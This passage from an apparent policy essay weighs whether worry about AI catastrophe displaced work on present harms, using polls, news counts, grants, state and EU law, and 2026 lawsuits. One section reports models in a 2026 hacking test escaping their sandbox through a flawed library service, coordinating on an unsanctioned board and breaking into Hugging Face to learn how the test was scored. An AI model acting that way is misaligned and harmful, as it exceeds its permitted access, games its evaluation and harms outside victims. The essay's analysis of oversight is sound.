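In the first and third rows, about as many people want a test for software that makes decisions on hiring or medical care as want the government to be able to block a dangerous system. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results would not support a legislator's claim that voters had asked for one of these ideas to be dropped to make room for the other. Support for the test on decision-making software had barely changed since March 2024, when it was 81%.

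Support for a pause depends much more on the wording. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. So the two pause polls in the table don't really contradict each other. Many people will accept a pause if the alternative is nothing, but prefer something milder when a pollster offers it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

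### What the newspapers covered

The newspaper example in the previous section showed that the share of articles on present harms can fall while their number rises. Testing this on real newspapers would require article counts from before and after the warnings of spring 2023. The largest recent counts do not separate the two periods, but they show how common each subject was overall.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and sort the negative effects of AI that each article described. Among the 16,312 articles that described at least one, the shares were as follows.

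| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

One article could count under several subjects. Existential risk got slightly more coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, but even there it was far from dominating the news.

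These figures are rough. When Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting with their own on 1,060 examples, they found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They could obtain the text of only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls. A small share of articles can also have a large influence if they are on the front page or if ministers read them. The count is good evidence against the idea that journalists wrote about little except extinction, but it cannot show whether the extinction stories replaced others.

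Such counts can mislead because outlets report different things under the same heading. A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets complained, for example, that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a woman eight months pregnant after a false face match. Coverage of "discrimination" could therefore grow a lot without drawing more attention to the people Gebru and Bender had in mind.

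Google searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much. ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so neither rise shows that the warnings helped. After adjustment for general interest in AI, when searches for existential risk were higher, searches for copyright tended to be somewhat lower and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, somewhat higher. Most other subjects showed no clear relationship.

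### Grants and research papers

Money is a better test than searches, because a foundation cannot spend the same dollar twice. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American funder of work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's effects on the public, mainly present harms.

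So the worst fear, that funders would abandon these groups once extinction was in the news, did not come true in 2023. But the figures cover only two recipients, too few to show much about the whole field, and a foundation may have begun considering a grant long before announcing it. The figures also leave out funding for work on catastrophic threats. If that funding grew faster, critics could fairly complain that their share had shrunk even as their budgets increased.

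Counts of research papers give some evidence on whether the two groups compete for the same people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 relevant papers. Judging by keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety (which includes loss of control and deceptive models), 2,959 were purely about ethics (which includes fairness and accountability), and 609 were mixed. Three of the conferences specialise in these subjects, so the near-equal totals partly reflect the choice of conferences, but they give no sign that research on ethics was disappearing.

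Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random.

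They concluded that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields. When the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of it comes from the usual structure of academic networks, in which a few people have many co-authors. Just over half of the repeat authors had used keywords from both lists, so the fields are also less divided than the first figure suggests.

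Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citations, so the two groups may read each other's papers more than they write papers together. A division between the groups also does not show that one took anything from the other. If anything, it suggests that a fairness researcher and someone who studies deceptive models are not easily interchangeable, so a university that hires one might not otherwise have hired the other.

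### What legislatures passed

Most AI laws passed by US states are not about catastrophe, which suggests that it has not taken over legislators' agendas. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025 alone. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed the frontier laws described earlier by October 2026. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in elections by late 2025.

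Congress has followed the same pattern. In May 2025 it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. None of the federal bills on catastrophic risk has passed.

Counting laws is a weak measure, though, because it gives a short, popular law against one kind of fake image the same weight as a law on hiring software, which affects thousands of employers and has powerful opponents. The 28 laws on election deepfakes do not help an applicant whom Plover rejects. Bills on present harms did well when they targeted fake images and badly when they targeted software like Plover. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March because he thought it would burden start-ups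 and drive away investment.

The two major government initiatives of autumn 2023 provide conflicting evidence of crowding out. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The Bletchley summit two days later gave critics stronger evidence that catastrophic threats were displacing present harms. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth covered all the risks to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international bodies could deal better with bias and misinformation. Present harms therefore got fewer seats and less time at the summit,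 but this does not show whether those other bodies did less about them as a result.

Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong about its effect on both policy and opinion. He pointed to Biden's order and to later cases in which safety and ethics campaigners had benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

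### Why the rules on high-risk uses came late

The EU AI Act's duties on powerful models started on time, while its duties on AI used in hiring, credit and policing were delayed by 16 months. At first, this seems to fit the crowding-out claim well.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
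| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused at first. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a wider plan to simplify Europe's digital rules and make its companies more competitive. It also did so because standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. For powerful models, the code of practice was already available.

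Catastrophic risk played no visible part in that argument, but it might have mattered in a less visible way. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk, and its AI Office had spent much of the previous year on powerful models. If the same officials would otherwise have written the guidance sooner, attention to frontier models delayed it. Staffing records could settle this. The late standards are harder to explain this way, because separate organisations were writing them.

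Colorado provides a cleaner comparison because its law had nothing to do with frontier models. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Polis had doubts from the start and asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect. They tried to agree on a simpler version in August 2025, at a special session called mainly to repair the state budget. The deal collapsed after technology companies objected to the proposed liability rules, and the legislature moved the start date from February to the end of June 2026. Legislators took up the law again that year. Business groups complained about cost and Polis worried about innovation, and neither argument depended on the threat of extinction.

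Federal policy is the strongest evidence for the rival explanation, that governments were deregulating AI generally and weakened present-harm rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophic threats. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including both the reporting duty for the largest models and the work on discrimination. If concern about catastrophe had been displacing work on discrimination, the reporting duty should have survived.

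Rules against discrimination then met a second kind of opposition. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. The four-fifths rule that Plover failed is part of that doctrine. In December he ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and in the order he criticised Colorado's by name, saying it might force models to produce false results. He was objecting to the law's purpose, and the objection did not depend on anything written about superintelligence.

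The reviews of Fable and GPT-5.6 showed that by 2026 the administration had become interested in one group of dangerous capabilities. It had turned against rules on bias more than a year earlier, so the new interest cannot have caused that change, although it may make the change harder to reverse.

### Britain's institute drops bias

The best documented case of displacement is British. When the government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks. An organisation with a single budget and technical staff thus stopped focusing on a present harm, citing graver dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments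 could not have detected this change, because it did not depend on public opinion.

Future threats did not simply displace present harms. The same announcement created a team to work with the Home Office on the criminal use of AI, including existing harms such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The government kept the present harms that the police deal with and dropped those that had become politically contentious. The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked heavy regulation. Ministers who wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop both bias and the word "safety", whatever they believed about extinction.

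## The case for regulating present and future harms together

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, argued in a London speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit that governments should not have to choose between the two kinds of harm (*Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She called AI-made bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks profound threats. She suggested that it is also "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased face recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

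Her examples are a good reason to care about both kinds of harm, but they are weaker evidence that one law should deal with both. The practical case for joint regulation depends on whether the same measures would help with both.

### Harms with a common cause

In the Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argued that present and future harms have common causes. One cause they gave is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted software to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Because the system had historically spent less on Black patients, the software discriminated against them, although nobody had designed it to. A much more capable model that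 optimized for the wrong stand-in could do far more damage.

The other main cause of both present and future harms is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

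However, harms that share a cause may still need different remedies. Brauner and Chan accepted that work on present and future harms sometimes differs. The health system could have its software predict illness instead of cost, but nobody knows how to make the equivalent repair to a model with hidden aims. Competition is a better target for joint regulation, because a penalty for skipping safety checks changes a company's incentives whichever harm the checks would have found.

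Brauner also co-wrote *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper that discussed social harms, malicious use and loss of control together. But it was about upcoming systems, so it did little for people already harmed by existing software.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can also support the same law without agreeing on why they want it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Such agreements suit cases where people need to act soon and are unlikely to settle their underlying disagreement in time. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

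They suggested four areas where such agreements might work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from hidden manipulation. In the last area, people who object to what companies do with surveillance now could vote for the same restriction as people who fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

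The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, tried something similar in 2023. Its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, legal liability for developers and closer scrutiny of their data and design choices, and one from the EU's draft AI Act, human oversight of automated systems. AI Now wanted developers to answer for their choices. The Center also hoped that scrutiny of training data would slow research into more capable AI, but a campaigner against biased software could support the scrutiny without sharing that aim.

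Stix and Maas recognised three weaknesses in such agreements. An agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. And people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which commits them to nothing. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. That is good advice, but the two groups are most likely to disagree about specific tests.

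### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make the disagreement look simpler than it is. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used them to describe four separate things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how large they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a harm can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another.

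| Harm | How capable is the AI? | When do the effects arrive? | How certain are they? | How large are they? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Ordinary | Now | Well documented | Serious for each person, and widespread |
| Lasting inequality caused by such software | Ordinary | Over decades | Uncertain | Possibly very large |
| An AI agent breaking into a company | Frontier | Now | It has happened | Limited so far |
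| An epidemic started with a model's help | Frontier or beyond | Unknown | Disputed | Possibly millions of deaths |

The lasting effects of current systems, in the second row, are easy to overlook if "long-term" means only advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting these effects.

Mixing the questions also leads people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. They disagreed more about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet than about timing.

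For a legislator, the certainty and size of a harm are probably more useful than when it occurs. Certainty affects how much evidence a regulator can demand, and size affects whether compensation afterwards would be enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023, an AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked another company would have counted as a long-term risk by nearly every criterion. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the steps.

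OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated network whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions, and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

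METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

The 2023 fast.ai essay on the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, predicted that a "rogue human" using AI would be a danger long before a rogue AI. The break-in doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had removed the filters and built a sandbox with a security flaw. The essay also warned about negligent people, and that warning has held up well.

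The harm was therefore present and certain by July 2026, although it still required a frontier model. It was small enough for the victim to stop. Such a small harm is weak evidence about a much larger loss of control, but people can no longer dismiss every loss of control as speculation.

### Which measures help with both

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* listed measures to accompany the 2023 letter, including audits, liability, control of computing power and labels for AI-generated content. Such lists make joint regulation look easy because they don't cover what each measure would find. The table compares seven measures.

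| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Audits | Help, if auditors see results from real use | Help, if auditors can see inside the developer |
| Incident reporting | Helps only if the law counts these harms as incidents | Helps, especially if near-misses count |
| Liability | Helps when victims can discover the cause | Helps mainly with smaller accidents that come first |
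| Compute thresholds | Hardly help | Help to find some of the developers |
| Bias testing | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Release limits | Help when the model itself produces the harm | Help against misuse by customers, but not with internal accidents |

Whistleblower protection is arguably the measure that best addresses both present harms and catastrophic threats. An engineer who knows that hiring software was trained on skewed data needs protection from dismissal, and so does one who knows that a sandbox leaks. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Such agreements can silence people about any kind of harm, but a law that protects only reports of catastrophic danger would not cover the engineer who knows about the hiring software.

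Audits for present and future harms can share legal powers but not much of the work. Brauner and Chan noted that auditors had already exposed bias in face recognition, and hoped auditors would also catch systems that subvert human control. Auditing Plover, the invented hiring system, requires employers' records and knowledge of discrimination law, while auditing Heron, the frontier model it is built on, requires the developer's internal logs and a way to look for hidden aims. A legislature could write the rules on access and independence once, then license separate auditors for each job.

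Incident reporting depends even more on how legislators define an incident. KQED reported that California's law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. It therefore did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced a few weeks earlier, would probably have covered the break-in. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), the bill would give companies seven days to report a model that tried to evade oversight or bypass its safeguards. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

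None of the categories that must be reported under Moran's bill covers discrimination. Adding it would achieve little, because Plover's bias showed up only across hundreds of applications. Discrimination therefore has to be reported through regular statistics, such as selection rates, rather than in the kind of urgent report a break-in requires.

Liability is weak against catastrophes that no company could pay for, but it works better for an accident the size of the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim is known and the company can pay. The prospect of damages gives OpenAI a reason to build a better sandbox, which should also make a worse escape less likely. The Center for AI Safety argued that liability would make companies treat safety as a priority rather than an afterthought, and this argument is strongest for accidents like the break-in.

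Compute thresholds and bias tests mostly address different problems. The Dutch tax system would have fallen far below any threshold meant for frontier models, so a threshold would not have helped the accused families. A bias test might have helped them, but it would not show whether a model can break into a network. There is a small overlap, because checking what the health software actually predicted could have exposed both discrimination and a wrongly specified goal.

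Release limits can prevent some present harms. A regulator could, for instance, hold back an image generator until it refuses to make sexual pictures of real people. But release limits would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened inside OpenAI's own test and involved a model it had not yet released. Plover would also remain a problem even if Heron passed every test before release.

The Center's other proposal, human oversight, is easier to apply to slow decisions than to fast ones. A recruiter can review a rejected application. But if the agents had spread their 17,000 actions over ten hours, a person approving them would have had about two seconds for each. For agents like these, oversight has to mean limits on what they can access and a quick way to stop them.

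### Where the two aims conflict

Openly released models create the hardest conflict between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophic ones. Outside researchers can use a model's weights to look for bias without the developer's permission, and a small company can use them to avoid depending on a large one. But the developer cannot recall the weights if someone finds that the model can help make a pathogen. Supervised access for approved researchers would preserve some of the scrutiny, but it would let a regulator or company decide who can criticise the model. Some people concerned with present harms do not favour openness, because open image models can produce sexual deepfakes.

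Secrecy causes a similar problem. Publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers, but a joint agency used to keeping such flaws secret might also withhold harmless information, such as Plover's selection rates, which would help rejected applicants. The incident reports that California's law requires go to the state's emergency services office, not the public. Legislators could reduce the risk of too much secrecy by setting a date for publishing each report after the company has repaired the flaw.

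A joint agency would also have to divide its experts between present harms and catastrophic threats. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, which shows how easily ministers can shift a shared staff toward one of them. Separate budgets fixed in law would make this harder, but they would stop the agency from moving people quickly in an emergency.

The conflict over state law is more political. Some federal proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules for frontier developers in exchange for limits on what states may do. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might accept a broad limit if the federal government gained real power to stop dangerous models. Someone who depends on a state or city law against biased hiring software could lose that protection and get nothing in return. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate uses, which avoids the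 worst version of this trade, but negotiators could widen the limit to win votes. Critics of broad limits warned in PYMNTS that states had moved faster than the federal government in some areas.

A single bill that covers everything also draws opposition from the opponents of each part. Moran thought incident reporting would have a better chance of passing if it were separated from the larger federal draft. Several narrow laws with common definitions may therefore be a more realistic way to regulate both kinds of harm than one large act.

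### Lawsuits that cover chatbots and rogue agents

In 2026, state attorneys general began to address both kinds of harm together under existing law. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the attorney general's office accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The complaint cited the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the chatbot's alleged use by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* listed claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit, writing that "No law has an AI exemption"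 (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

After the July break-in, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena. Its announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), treated the agents' attack as a data breach, a category state lawyers already knew.

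On 14 October, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI. Their complaints covered dangerous medical advice, encouragement to suicide and "cyberhacking agents", a term used in one complaint, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho attributed lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" to the same reckless conduct. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and was reviewing misaligned models, and had found nothing close to the July incident.

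Some of the states went well beyond ordinary consumer protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that they wanted courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models could be shown to align with human values. Such an order would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does. But a judge has no better test for a model's hidden aims than a licensing board has, and would probably have less technical help.

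California's suit of 16 November is mainly about the agents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of them more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. The announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly testing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

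Old laws can reach both kinds of harm, but they do not fit both equally well. A parent can argue that OpenAI misled families about a product their children used. But Hugging Face was attacked during a test it had no part in, so California relies on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalties may also be too small to matter. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would total $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants repayment of what others lost and an order to change OpenAI's conduct.

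The lawsuits suggest that sorting AI harms into "present" and "future" no longer works very well, because attorneys general can now sue over AI agents that attack companies. The harms still differ in how certain they are. Idaho put a forecast of civilisational collapse beside deaths that have already happened, and the forecast needs the same kind of justification that critics demanded in 2023.

Combining the two kinds of harm can also leave out some present harms. As reported, these suits concern children, dangerous advice, violence and hacking, which alarm voters of both parties. None of the reported claims is about biased decisions on jobs or loans, so an applicant Plover rejected would gain nothing even if every state won.
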